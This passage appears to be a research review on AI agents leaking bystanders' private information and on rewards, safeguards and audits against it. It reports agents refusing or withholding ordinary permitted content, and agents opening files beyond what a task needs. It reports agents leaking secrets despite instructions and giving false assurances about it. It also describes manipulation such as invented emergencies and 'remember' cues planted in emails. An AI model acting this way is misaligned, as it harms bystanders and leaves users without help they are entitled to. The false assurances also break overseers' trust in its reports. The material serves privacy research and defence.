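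During training, the model writes four answers to a request. A judge model reads what the annotators wrote about the two older messages for the same scenario, then compares the new answers in pairs, scoring each comparison from −2 to +2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the other three. Answers less than half as long as the older messages lose up to four points, because the model could otherwise avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

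Tamber and colleagues also tried a judge that had learned from the annotations beforehand and wasn't given them during scoring. It learned about leaks and overall preferences but not omissions, which the researchers considered too rare to teach reliably.

| Model and reward | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Lan's keyword reward | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
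| Judge trained on annotations | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| Judge shown the annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Lan's keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Judge trained on annotations | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge shown the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

All the rewards substantially reduced leaks, but the keyword reward and the trained judge did so partly by teaching the models to say less. The judge that could read people's explanations did best overall. After training with it, Nemotron leaked half as often and omitted slightly less.

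These are small models, and they remain poor at the task. GPT-5.5 avoided both errors in 63.2% of cases without this training, and in 70.7% with the extra rule in its prompt. A leading model might not gain as much from the training as Nemotron did.

Later training can also undo a model's training to withhold private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on harmless data to make it more helpful can lead it to disclose private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer would therefore need to retest for leaks after every update, even one unrelated to privacy.

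### When caution turns into refusal

The simplest way to stop an agent from leaking is to have it refuse whenever other people come up. Commercial agents already do some of this, and how often they refuse seems to depend heavily on the type of information. *FORGETMENOT* reports that the agents it audited refused most often for identifiers, at 31.3%, and rarely for preferences, at 4.8%. Such an agent might refuse to repeat the phone number on the flour mill's own website but reveal in public which colleagues an employee dislikes. Products also differ, with Gemini citing a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of cases and the companion app Replika in 2.5%.

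Refusal also fails users who have good reason to talk about others. Tamber and colleagues found an example in the PrivacyLens benchmark, in which a user asks her agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The benchmark's labels mark her partner's relevant family medical history as sensitive, though the clinic has asked for it, so an agent that scored well would send an incomplete email. PrivAct, a recent preference-training method, takes its list of sensitive facts from the same labels, so models trained with it may be learning the same mistake.

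An agent that often refuses tasks may still leak information in the ones it attempts. The corrected figures for AgentCIBench showed that GPT-5.4's refusals had hidden some of its tendency to leak. In the same test by Goel and Gurevych, Kimi K2.6 refused 22.2% of the tasks and leaked in 80.2% of those it attempted.

Training can teach agents to withhold too much, even when the reward is meant to prevent it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to protect their users' interests when dealing with another party. In some runs, the reward rose while usefulness fell by 6.7 to 8.1 percentage points. The share of replies that leaked nothing but were of little use rose from 0.5% to 19.6%, although the reward included a term for usefulness.

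*HEAMS* (2026), a test of agents' memory systems, shows that withholding everything makes an agent much less helpful. With no access to its memory of the user, an agent leaked in 2.9% of tasks but gave a helpful answer in only 34%. When it could see everything, it leaked in 69% and helped in 95%. Only 33% of its answers were both helpful and free of leaks without memory, and 29% with it. Neither extreme is much use to someone like Maya, who wants a diary that mentions people.

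A refusal can also reveal that there is a secret, as the arithmetic about the sister's pregnancy showed. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) offers some evidence that software responds to this clue. An agent tried to guess facts about simulated users, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The users refused more often when the true answer was sensitive, and after a refusal the agent's next guess shifted towards the sensitive answers. These are correlations among simulated users, but Maya's agent could easily give the same kind of clue to another agent on a forum full of them.

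### Private details in the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model can keep a secret in its answer while stating it in the reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often. Letting models reason for longer made their answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in its reasoning summaries.

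Reasoning doesn't always do much to keep sensitive information out of answers either. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether models reveal sensitive conclusions they have pieced together from scattered details. Turning reasoning on lowered the leak rate of four models from 89.4% to 81.4%, and some conclusions appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Lan's method makes this problem worse because it requires the model to go through every private fact before it writes. Each time Maya's agent drafted a diary entry, it would note "supplier's chemotherapy: inappropriate to share" in its reasoning, then leave the chemotherapy out of the published entry. Readers normally see only the entry, but logs may keep the reasoning, an attacker may be able to extract it, and Green and colleagues found that parts of it sometimes slip into the answer.

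In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models to follow instructions in their reasoning as well as in their answers. A model has to consider a fact somehow to decide whether to reveal it, but its reasoning could perhaps refer to "the supplier's reason" without repeating the diagnosis.

### The price of a leak and the price of an omission

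Since training usually trades one error for the other, a developer needs some way to compare them. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to mention a bystander, and 100 of these mentions would be improper. Two invented models handle them as follows:

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Improper mentions it publishes (of 100) | 5 | 20 |
| Proper mentions it withholds (of 900) | 270 | 45 |

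If one simply counts errors, the lenient model is far better, with 65 against 275. But a leak may do much more harm than an omission. Let a leak cost *L* and a wrong omission cost *B*. The strict model is better when its total cost is lower:

```
5L + 270B < 20L + 45B
     225B < 15L
        L > 15B
```

The strict model prevents 15 leaks but makes 225 extra omissions, or 15 for each leak prevented. Maya would surely give up 15 harmless remarks about her family to avoid announcing the sister's pregnancy. But 15 omissions are far too many to prevent a leak of the barista's joke about the oven, which would embarrass him slightly at worst.

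The threshold also depends on how common improper mentions are. The strict model publishes 5% of the improper mentions instead of 20%, and withholds 30% of the proper ones instead of 5%. If a share *s* of all mentions is improper, it is better when:

```
L / B > 0.25 × (1 − s) / (0.15 × s)

s =  1%:  L > 165B
s = 10%:  L > 15B
s = 50%:  L > 1.7B
```

Improper mentions are probably rare in the bakery's order book and common in the family chat. The strict model could therefore be much too cautious with the order book and about right with the chat, which is a good reason not to train a model to apply one level of caution to a whole mailbox.

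The same costs give a rule for a single mention. If the agent thinks a mention is improper with probability *p*, publishing it has an expected cost of *pL* and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Withholding is better when:

```
p > B / (L + B)
```

If *L* is 15*B*, the threshold is 1/16, so the agent should withhold anything it thinks has more than about a 6% chance of being improper. This works only if the agent's estimates are reasonably accurate.

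Tamber and colleagues' results show how much the exchange rate varies in practice. Nemotron trained with the judge that had learned from annotations leaked 0.8 percentage points less than the version whose judge could see them, and omitted 11.2 points more. It is the better choice only if a leak costs more than 14 times as much as an omission. The extra rule in the prompt was a much better deal for Claude Opus 4.7. It cut leaks by 11.3 points and added 5.7 points of omissions, so it pays off if a leak costs more than half as much as an omission. GPT-5.5 improved on both counts, so for that model the ratio doesn't matter. (These rates count whole messages, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of each mention.)

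### Who should set the ratio

In the invented example, the 270 omissions mostly hurt Maya, because her diary becomes dull or her agent becomes tiresome, while the leaks mostly hurt the people she writes about. Maya therefore has a reason to set the ratio too low, and her sister has a reason to set it too high. A leak can also hurt Maya if her sister stops speaking to her, and an employee may lose well-earned praise when the agent leaves out a name.

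When researchers design a reward, they set how bad a leak is relative to an omission, often without discussing it. If a case has as many required keywords as restricted ones, Lan's standard reward treats a leak and an omission as equally bad. Tamber and colleagues leaned toward preventing leaks. Their annotation page warned people if they preferred a message after marking it as the only one with a leak, which discouraged them from judging that a small leak was worth it.

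Developers can choose in practice, but their customers are the users. A user notices when an agent is unhelpful and may switch to another, while the supplier doesn't know the agent exists. Market pressure will therefore tend to push the ratio down.

A fairer method would be to ask people who don't know whether they will be the agent's user or someone mentioned in the user's data. Most people who get an agent will be the user of one or two and will also appear in the mailboxes of everyone they write to, so both leaks and needless omissions affect them. A developer could ask a broad sample how many harmless omissions they would accept to prevent one leak of a pregnancy, a diagnosis or a pay request, and publish the answers as minimum ratios. Users could make their agents stricter than the minimum, but not more lenient about material the agent selects by itself. They could still decide to publish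 a particular sentence after reading it.

The worst leaks, such as revealing the address of someone who has fled a violent partner, still need a fixed prohibition, because an average ratio is inadequate for them.

Setting a ratio also doesn't mean that training will achieve it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, the researchers first gave required facts four times as much weight in the reward as restricted ones, then reversed the ratio. This sixteenfold change lowered the leak rate on PrivacyLens from 38.5% to 32.3%, and helpfulness fell from 2.12 to 2.01 out of 3. A developer would have to measure the finished model's errors rather than rely on the weights.

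### Generalising, omitting and asking

An agent has better options than refusing to write about people. The strict model looks bad in the example largely because each of its 270 mistakes loses the whole mention. Suppose it replaced the private detail with something vaguer, and that this lost only a fifth of the value of a proper mention:

```
5L + 270 × B/5 < 20L + 45B
            9B < 15L
             L > 0.6B
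```

The strict model would then be better even if a leak did somewhat less harm than an omission. The one-fifth figure is invented, but it may be close, because "Our flour is running late" gives readers nearly everything they wanted from the original sentence.

Some evidence suggests that people value this approach. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study by Tran and colleagues in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether various disclosures were appropriate. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. But the calculation assumes that the vaguer version reveals nothing improper, so it doesn't cover saying "a supplier is unwell" in a town with only one supplier.

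When even a vague version would give the secret away, the agent has to omit the detail, but this can hurt the agent's performance less than one might expect. *SPILLage* reports that removing irrelevant personal details before shopping agents started work raised their success rate by up to 17.9 percentage points, because the agents had less to distract them. A diary is different because some of its charm comes from details that no task requires.

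Asking is best when the user has context that the agent lacks. Maya might know, for instance, that the supplier has been telling the whole town about the chemotherapy and would welcome sympathy. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi et al. (2025) found that resolving ambiguity improved models' privacy judgments by up to 13.3% in precision and 22.3% in recall, two standard measures of accuracy.

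But questions take up the user's time. The strict model would withhold 365 of the 1,000 mentions, 95 of them correctly. If it asked about all 365 and each diary entry had ten possible mentions, Maya would get three or four questions a week, mostly about things that were fine to publish.

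## Safeguards outside the model: separated memory, flow checks and user approval

An agent that asks before publishing private information must first recognize that the information may be private. Prompts and training leave this to the model that writes the post, which has the supplier's diagnosis in its context throughout. Developers can also build safeguards into the surrounding software, either to keep the diagnosis from that model or to stop the post before it is published.

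### Keeping private mail away from the writer

An agent can't publish an email it has never read. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits a personal agent into two language models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and data and selects the facts the task needs. The second talks to the outside world and receives only those facts. The minimiser finishes before any outsider says anything, so outsiders can't persuade it to release more. If the second model needs another fact, it has to ask the user.

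The researchers tested this on invented users, each with 26 personal facts, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Some of the outsiders asked plain questions, and others made up an emergency to get an answer. These are the results for Gemini Ultra:

| Agent and questioner | Private facts withheld | Proper facts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain questions | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| Split agent, plain questions | 96.8% | 83.9% |
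| One model, invented emergency | 33.1% | 98.0% |
| Split agent, invented emergency | 93.2% | 90.3% |

The split helps most against manipulation, which isn't the problem with Maya's diary. With honest questioners it prevented most of the remaining leaks but made the agent somewhat less useful. The split also needs a precise task. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, the share of private facts withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, and "write a frank weekly diary" is nearly as vague. All 26 facts were about the user, so the test doesn't show how well a minimiser would protect a supplier. This design still requires a judgment that the late flour belongs in the diary and the chemotherapy doesn't, but the minimiser makes it earlier, where no outsider can interfere.

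Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, replaces the judgment with a fixed rule. Each item in the agent's memory carries a list of the people who were in the conversation it came from. The item may enter a new prompt only if everyone who will see the result is on that list:

```
viewers now ⊆ audience then
```

The family chat is the audience for the sister's pregnancy news, so the agent can use it when replying there. Anyone can read the diary, so only public items can enter the prompt for a diary entry. The pregnancy, the chemotherapy, the advance and the landlord's threat all stay out, so the model can't paraphrase them or hint at them. The only information the software needs about bystanders is who took part in each conversation.

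No forbidden fact got through in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios. As Liu points out, this follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. The rule also over-blocks, which Liu accepts. The news that the flour was late came in the same private email as the diagnosis, so the diary could not include it as the reason for the missing rye bread. Maya could get around this by spending a couple of minutes each week writing a few lines for the diary process to use, and she would be choosing the material herself.

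The rule would also need care in a product like OpenClaw, which Liu describes as keeping one global memory. The software works out the viewers from the channel, so a post written during a scheduled check in Maya's private main conversation would have no protection. Each public post would therefore need its own fresh process. That process would also need to run without a tool for opening the mailbox, because Liu's guarantee covers the agent's memory but not its other actions. Condensed notes that mix several conversations are also awkward to handle. They have no single audience, so Liu's system withholds them from everyone except the user.

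The more common approach, separating memory by user, does not protect bystanders. *AIM* (2026), for example, marks each memory as public or as private to one user. This stops other users of the system from reading Maya's memories, but it treats her sister's news the same way as Maya's own.

### Following the supplier's email through a labelling system

A less drastic approach lets the agent read everything but tracks where the information goes. In information flow control, software attaches labels to data, copies those labels to anything made from the data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a system for personal agents and called it FlowSeal. It would handle the supplier's email roughly like this:

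1. The software registers Monday's email as a protected record. The label gives the owner (the supplier), the category (health) and the people who may receive it.
2. The agent opens the email. Code outside the model notices this and treats the record as part of what the agent now knows.
3. The agent writes a note, "Flour late, supplier having chemo", which inherits the email's label. A note based on two people's emails would need permission from both.
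4. On Sunday the agent tries to post the diary entry. The code intercepts the post before it goes out and finds that the supplier has not approved the forum as a recipient.
5. A checker, which is a separate call to a language model, receives the protected records and the draft but none of the agent's conversation. It answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. Here it should answer BLOCKED.
6. The agent can rewrite the entry or request permission. The request goes to the supplier, as the owner of the record, and not to Maya.

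The release rule is therefore:

```
release the post if  the forum may receive every record behind it
                 OR  checker(records, post) = SAFE
```

The agent cannot skip the check, because ordinary code runs it every time the agent tries to send or publish something.

The tests suit the bystander problem unusually well because the secrets can belong to someone other than the agent's user. In one scenario, a woman's agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife tries to get it. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items. Against one kind of attack, it leaked 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for an elaborate set of privacy instructions. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best alternative.

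Agents under FlowSeal shared too little when sharing was appropriate. In a version of the test where the owner would consent if asked, they shared 32.7% of the information, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four rival defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

FlowSeal also depends heavily on its checker, a model that makes a narrow judgment the conversation can't influence. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked every unapproved recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, leaks in one test rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

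The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. It might miss "our flour supplier has lost their hair but not their sense of humour", which would reveal nearly as much to the town as the diagnosis. The checker can also be too strict, because it is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, including a summary. If the protected record is the whole email, that instruction also covers "our flour is running late". Labelling only the sentence about chemotherapy as protected would solve this, but someone would first have to find that sentence.

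### Who writes the labels

FlowSeal can use existing data, such as the sender of an email, to decide who owns a record. This works for the supplier, but it fails if Maya's mother writes "your sister is pregnant", because the system would ask the mother for permission to share the sister's secret.

Privacy Conductor, a system by Thornton and colleagues, gives the best evidence on wrong labels. It controls which documents a model may see and does not read drafts. A fixed program between the model and the document store compares each document's label with the requester's role and relationship to the person the document is about. In a fictional clinic, the program followed the human-written labels without error across 2,520 combinations of requester and document.

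The researchers then had language models write the labels for the same 105 documents, in seven configurations. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78 to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of roles allowed to see a document for only 23 to 80%. As a result, the program released between 9 and 64 things it should have withheld, and refused between 26 and 100 legitimate requests. Labelling the same documents five times with identical instructions also changed between 13 and 124 decisions, depending on the configuration, and taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

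One person wrote most or all of the reference labels, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements. That can't explain why a model gave inconsistent answers. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's contents don't determine who should receive it, which seems true of Maya's mailbox too. A reader can tell from the supplier's email that it concerns cancer, but not whether half the town already knows.

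Maya won't label thousands of emails by hand, so a workable default would be to treat every private message as unpublishable and let her mark the exceptions. This wouldn't work for an agent that answers her mail, but a weekly diary needs only a few facts.

### Checking a draft before it goes out

A checker can also judge each disclosure directly, without labels written in advance. Wang and Zhang (2026) built one, AgentPrivAudit, in *AgentPrivArena*. Whenever the agent reads something, an extractor lists the information flows that might result, describing each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. Before the agent sends anything, a second step allows each flow, blocks it or replaces the detail with something vaguer.

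Because the researchers could change the checker's question while keeping everything else the same, their experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of disclosure rules. They ran five models on 389 tasks with working email, chat and calendar services, and used GPT-5.4 for all the checking.

| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
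| Checker asks: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Checker asks: does the task need this? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Checker asks: is this flow appropriate here? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The last two questions, which resemble the purpose rule and the source rule, both did better than the only question written specifically to protect other people. One likely reason is that secrets such as "having chemo" don't look like identifying information. The small changes in helpfulness are encouraging, though more than one task in six still leaked under the best rule. The checker also can't assess facts that the extractor fails to list.

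*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent writes a draft. A planning model records whose information each step would use, where it came from and what each recipient already knows. Another stage estimates what the recipient could infer. In an early trial without this safeguard, an agent sent a manager an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions", which revealed a confidential audit of that manager. A filter for private facts would not have flagged those words. The system then compares the plan with social norms and approves it, blocks it or consults the user. It always blocks a high-risk disclosure about a third party, however useful the disclosure.

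The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, a benchmark they call PrivacyBench (unrelated to the earlier benchmark of that name by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues). Across six models, PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53 to 80%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of whole sequences without a leak rose from 37.8% to 68.8%. More than nine in ten leaking tasks involved an email, so these figures are weaker evidence about public posts. Public posts are also harder for the system because it would have to guess what the supplier's other customers already know.

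The loss of usefulness varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score for completing tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.94, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Much of the loss brought no gain in privacy. In 201 of the 240 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash newly failed under PrivacyFlow, it had leaked nothing with or without the system. It usually failed because its message lacked something the recipient needed. The process also took nearly four times as long with PrivacyFlow.

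Staab and colleagues examined 200 of the remaining leaks. In half, the planner had included more detail than the task required, and in 31%, the system had misjudged how sensitive something was or whether the recipient was entitled to it. Another 11.5% involved context or inference, such as mentioning "medical hardship" to a hospital creditor that could look up the patient's records. The final model can also depart from an approved plan, because the plan is only guidance. For Maya's diary, the finished text would still need to be checked.

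The system consulted the user in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. The "user" was another language model, which accepted most proposals. When the researchers counted its approvals as respecting privacy, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that were both leak-free and reasonably useful rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. That way of counting makes sense for the user's own secrets but not for the supplier's.

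### Do people notice leaks in a draft?

A real user might at least catch mistakes. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 adults in the United States. Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as replying to a friend or posting on Facebook, and wrote a message. They then read an agent's version, which always contained sensitive information, and said which they preferred. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. Participants then rated how harmful it would be to reveal each sensitive item.

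48.0% of participants preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The participants' own messages had revealed, on average, 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The messages they were willing to accept revealed 55.0%, or 38.4% counting only participants who strictly preferred the agent's version. Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Another 20% rejected it because their own message sounded more like them, which would offer little protection against an agent that imitates its user well.

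These figures may be too favourable, because writing a message first probably made participants more attentive than people who just click "approve". They may also be too unfavourable, because every draft contained a leak and the people in the stories were imaginary. Maya would surely read a sentence about her sister more carefully than a stranger would read one about an invented patient.

The results are more worrying for bystanders because the main measure depends on the participant's own view of harm. A disclosure that would upset only the person it describes doesn't count if the participant thinks it is fine. In one scenario, participants played a therapist posting on Facebook about a patient's recovery. Their own drafts revealed 38.5% of the items marked as sensitive under general privacy norms, but only 21% of the items they considered harmful. One participant wrote a post that named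 the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober. Participants also tended to rate leaks of their own information as more harmful than the leaks in this scenario. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for information about other people, broader social norms should take precedence over the user's preferences.

Maya could also miss the problem because she already knows about the chemotherapy, so the sentence doesn't surprise her, and because it is kind and makes the diary better. Approving a pleasant paragraph that somebody else has written also takes much less thought than writing one. People can be careful with others' secrets when they write their own drafts. In a scenario about a job candidate's traumatic experience, participants' own drafts revealed only 5% of the sensitive items.

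An approval screen that explains what a message reveals might help. After the researchers told participants what information the agent's message revealed, whom it affected and who would receive it, the share who raised privacy concerns about such agents rose from 15.3% to 36.7%. The researchers didn't ask participants to choose again, so it is unclear whether the information would have changed anyone's decision. Before Maya decides whether to approve her agent's message, the screen could highlight one line and explain: "This reveals to the public that your flour supplier has cancer. It comes from a private email they sent you on Monday."

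## How a disclosure rule could be audited

Approving entries one at a time wouldn't tell Maya how often her agent gets them wrong. Someone would have to compare many posts with a stated rule and count the ones that break it. The Moltbook studies did something similar, but they counted disclosures about users rather than bystanders. An audit for bystanders would need several more parts, and researchers have already tried most of them separately.

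### Writing a rule that an agent can break

A developer could defend almost any post under a rule like "respect other people's privacy". The source rule is a better starting point. A version for Maya's diary might read:

```
The agent may not publish a fact about an identifiable bystander
that reached the user privately, unless
  (a) the bystander has made the fact public, or
  (b) the user has read the exact sentence and approved it.
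```

The auditor then has to define the rule's terms. "Identifiable" could mean that someone who lives in the town and has read the agent's earlier posts could name the person. "Publishing" a fact has to include hinting at it, or an agent could write that the supplier has lost their hair without breaking the rule.

The auditor can find mistakes in the rule by trying it on easy cases. The rule correctly forbids the draft about chemotherapy, but it also forbids "Our flour is running late", because that news came in the same private email. It needs a third exception, for facts about the user's own affairs that reveal nothing about a bystander's health, family, money or beliefs. The auditor can also give two people the same posts and files and compare their verdicts. If they often disagree, the wording is still too vague.

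In *PrivacyPeek*, which tests whether agents open more private data than a task requires, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how to set such a boundary in advance. Before running any model, they asked whether the agent could complete the task correctly without each item in a case. If it could, the item was out of bounds, even if it would have been useful background. The timing matters because an auditor who writes the rule after reading the posts may fit it to them. In a real workplace, the researchers want the person responsible for the work, rather than the agent, to set the limits with a privacy reviewer or similar expert.

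### Surveying people's expectations

An agent can follow a rule perfectly and still upset people if the rule is a bad one. Auditors can check the rule with a survey in which people read short descriptions of information flows and rate each one on a five-point scale, from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. Each description differs from a base case in one parameter:

```
Base:        A baker's AI agent tells readers of a public forum that
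             the bakery's flour supplier is having chemotherapy.
Sender:      The baker tells them herself.
Recipient:   The agent tells the bakery's staff.
Subject:     The baker is the one having chemotherapy.
Type:        The supplier's van has broken down.
Principle:   The supplier has agreed to the post.
```

If ratings rise sharply when the supplier has agreed, consent is the likely reason, because nothing else has changed. With five parameters and five options for each, this method needs only 1 + 5 × 4 = 21 descriptions, while covering every combination would take 5⁵ = 3,125. But it misses combinations that matter. Consent may make a big difference on a public forum and hardly any among the staff, so the auditor should add a few combinations that seem likely to produce different results.

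A 2018 survey on smart-home devices by Apthorpe and colleagues shows what such ratings look like. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) reuse its 6,912 descriptions and summarise its results in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*. People found it much less acceptable for a fitness tracker to send recorded audio than exercise data. The conditions they objected to most were use for advertising and indefinite storage. A public post is, in effect, also stored indefinitely, though these people were rating devices, not diaries. In Tran and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users, anonymisation mattered more than the recipient's trustworthiness, which suggests adding a version that omits anything identifying the supplier.

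Ratings like these measure opinions, which may differ from norms. An average can also hide disagreement. If people who imagine being the baker give the post a 4 and people who imagine being the supplier give it a 2, the average of 3 describes neither group. Auditors should assign raters to these roles at random and publish both averages. For material that the agent selects by itself, answers from the supplier role should probably count for more, because suppliers bear most of the harm.

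A national survey also can't establish what Maya's family has agreed about the pregnancy, or whether a norm of silence about pay is fair. It is best used to set a default for cases where the agent knows nothing more specific.

### Asking a model the same questions

An auditor can give the same descriptions to a language model. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026), in *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, call the model's rating of a flow its "privacy bias". The gap between that rating and the expected one is the "privacy bias delta". Expected ratings can come from a survey, a law or some other standard:

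```
delta = average distance between the model's ratings
        and the expected ratings
```

If people rated the chemotherapy post 1.8 on average and a model rated it 4, the distance for that flow would be 2.2. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that developers, companies choosing a model and policymakers could use the measure.

The main difficulty is that models change their answers when the wording changes. In their 2024 version, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu put each smart-home question to the open models in 11 wordings, each with three orderings of the answer scale. They kept a flow only if at least 30 of the 33 prompts produced a valid answer and a majority of the answers agreed. This filter makes the remaining results more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the unclear cases, such as the supplier's email.

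A model's size and compression also affect how it rates a disclosure. Two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send its owner's heart rate to close family in an emergency. The 13-billion-parameter versions rated it strongly acceptable. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware reversed some other ratings. A user who runs a compressed model at home therefore can't rely on an audit of the uncompressed model.

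The same researchers can get opposite results for the same model. In the 2024 version of Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's paper, GPT-4o mini consistently rated sharing data for advertising or indefinite storage as unacceptable. In the 2026 version, they report that it rated both as acceptable. An auditor should repeat such a test with different methods before publishing a verdict on a product.

A model's ratings are also weak evidence of its conduct, as PrivacyLens showed, so they work best as a quick first check. A model that rates the chemotherapy post as acceptable probably shouldn't be writing Maya's diary, but passing this check doesn't mean a model won't publish the post.

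### Planting invented people in a test account

An auditor can test an agent's conduct by creating a mailbox in which every bystander is fictional and every fact has a known origin. *FORGETMENOT* describes a version of this test for five commercial products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers invented two users, using a list of 83 kinds of personal information, and gave them unusual details. If a product later repeated one of these details, the researchers could tell that it came from the account and not from the model's general knowledge.

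The invented facts were about the users, but the same technique would work for bystanders. An invented supplier could have treatment at a clinic that doesn't exist. A search for the clinic's name would miss a paraphrase, so whoever judges the posts also needs a list of everything in the mailbox:

| Planted fact | Person | How Maya learned it | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | Supplier | Private email | Leave out |
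| Flour late until Thursday | Supplier | Private email | Include |
| Five-star review | Customer | Public website | Include |
| Pregnancy, until June | Sister | Family chat | Leave out |
| Pregnancy, from June | Sister | Her public announcement | May include |

The test would run past June, so the sister's news would become public partway through. The auditor would repeat the test several times, because a model can write different entries from the same notes.

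Suppose Maya's sister complains and Maya deletes the family chat from the agent's memory. An auditor should check whether the news is gone. According to *FORGETMENOT*, all five products still revealed some information after complete deletion, including some about health and self-harm. Checking the memory page that users can see is not enough, because it showed about 20% less than the products had stored.

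Other people's wording can affect what an agent stores. When pasted text contained cues such as "remember", storage rose by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. People often write "remember that..." in ordinary emails, so someone who has never used an agent could cause it to store something. In a proof of concept, Gemini also leaked stored information to outside email recipients, at a rate of 31.9%.

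### Catching hints as well as statements

An audit that only searches for planted facts will miss a post that lets readers guess them. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025; later retitled *Beyond Jailbreaking*) counts both explicit and implicit leaks. An agent leaks someone's depression explicitly if it states the diagnosis, and implicitly if it mentions a sertraline prescription and regular psychotherapy, from which a reader can work it out. To detect implicit leaks, the audit has a model predict the secret several times from slightly altered copies of the conversation, and counts a leak if the model keeps making the same correct prediction.

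In the tests, a second program talks to the agent and tries to learn a secret the agent has been told to protect. It succeeded in up to 75% of conversations. Leaks were most likely after 10 to 20 exchanges, which suggests that an audit of Maya's agent should cover its replies to comments as well as the diary. A persistent questioner is much harder to resist than an ordinary reader, though, so the 75% rate is weak evidence of how often a diary would leak secrets when nobody is trying to extract them.

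An auditor could use two test mailboxes to detect hints without having to define them. In one, the supplier's email explains the late flour by mentioning chemotherapy, and in the other it gives no reason. The agent writes diary entries from each, and people who know about both mailboxes guess which one each entry came from. If nothing has leaked, they should be right about half the time. If they are right for 70 entries out of 100, the diary is leaking information, even if no entry mentions illness.

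*AgentTell* uses a similar control for actions, running each web task with and without a secret in the agent's context and changing the secret between runs. This separates a real leak from an agent's habit of choosing the same option. Agents that had learned a secret revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions, although the user had told them not to and a neutral option was available. The secrets belonged to the user, but the same thing could happen to a bystander if an agent booked a table for Maya's sister and chose the "expectant mothers" menu. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an outsider can infer stored facts from an agent's choices without seeing its records.

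An auditor should also check what the agent did and ignore what it reports about itself. In 18.1% of the AgentTell sessions, the agent wrote in its own notes that it must not share the secret, and in 56.7% of those it revealed the secret anyway. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent gave false assurances.

### Recording what the agent opened

An agent that reads a bystander's medical history but doesn't mention it will pass a test that checks only its posts. Zhang and colleagues therefore inspected what the tools returned to the agent in each of PrivacyPeek's 1,182 cases. In one case, a scholarship committee needs facts from a particular document, and a second file with almost the same name describes a student's psychiatric treatment. An agent that opens the second file has read more than it should have, even if its report reveals nothing private.

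The share of cases in which agents opened forbidden material ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, across ten agents. Agents that completed more tasks tended to open more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Five agents were also tested with an instruction to avoid unnecessary data, and the rate fell for all of them, but by less than half in each case. These models are no longer the best available, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

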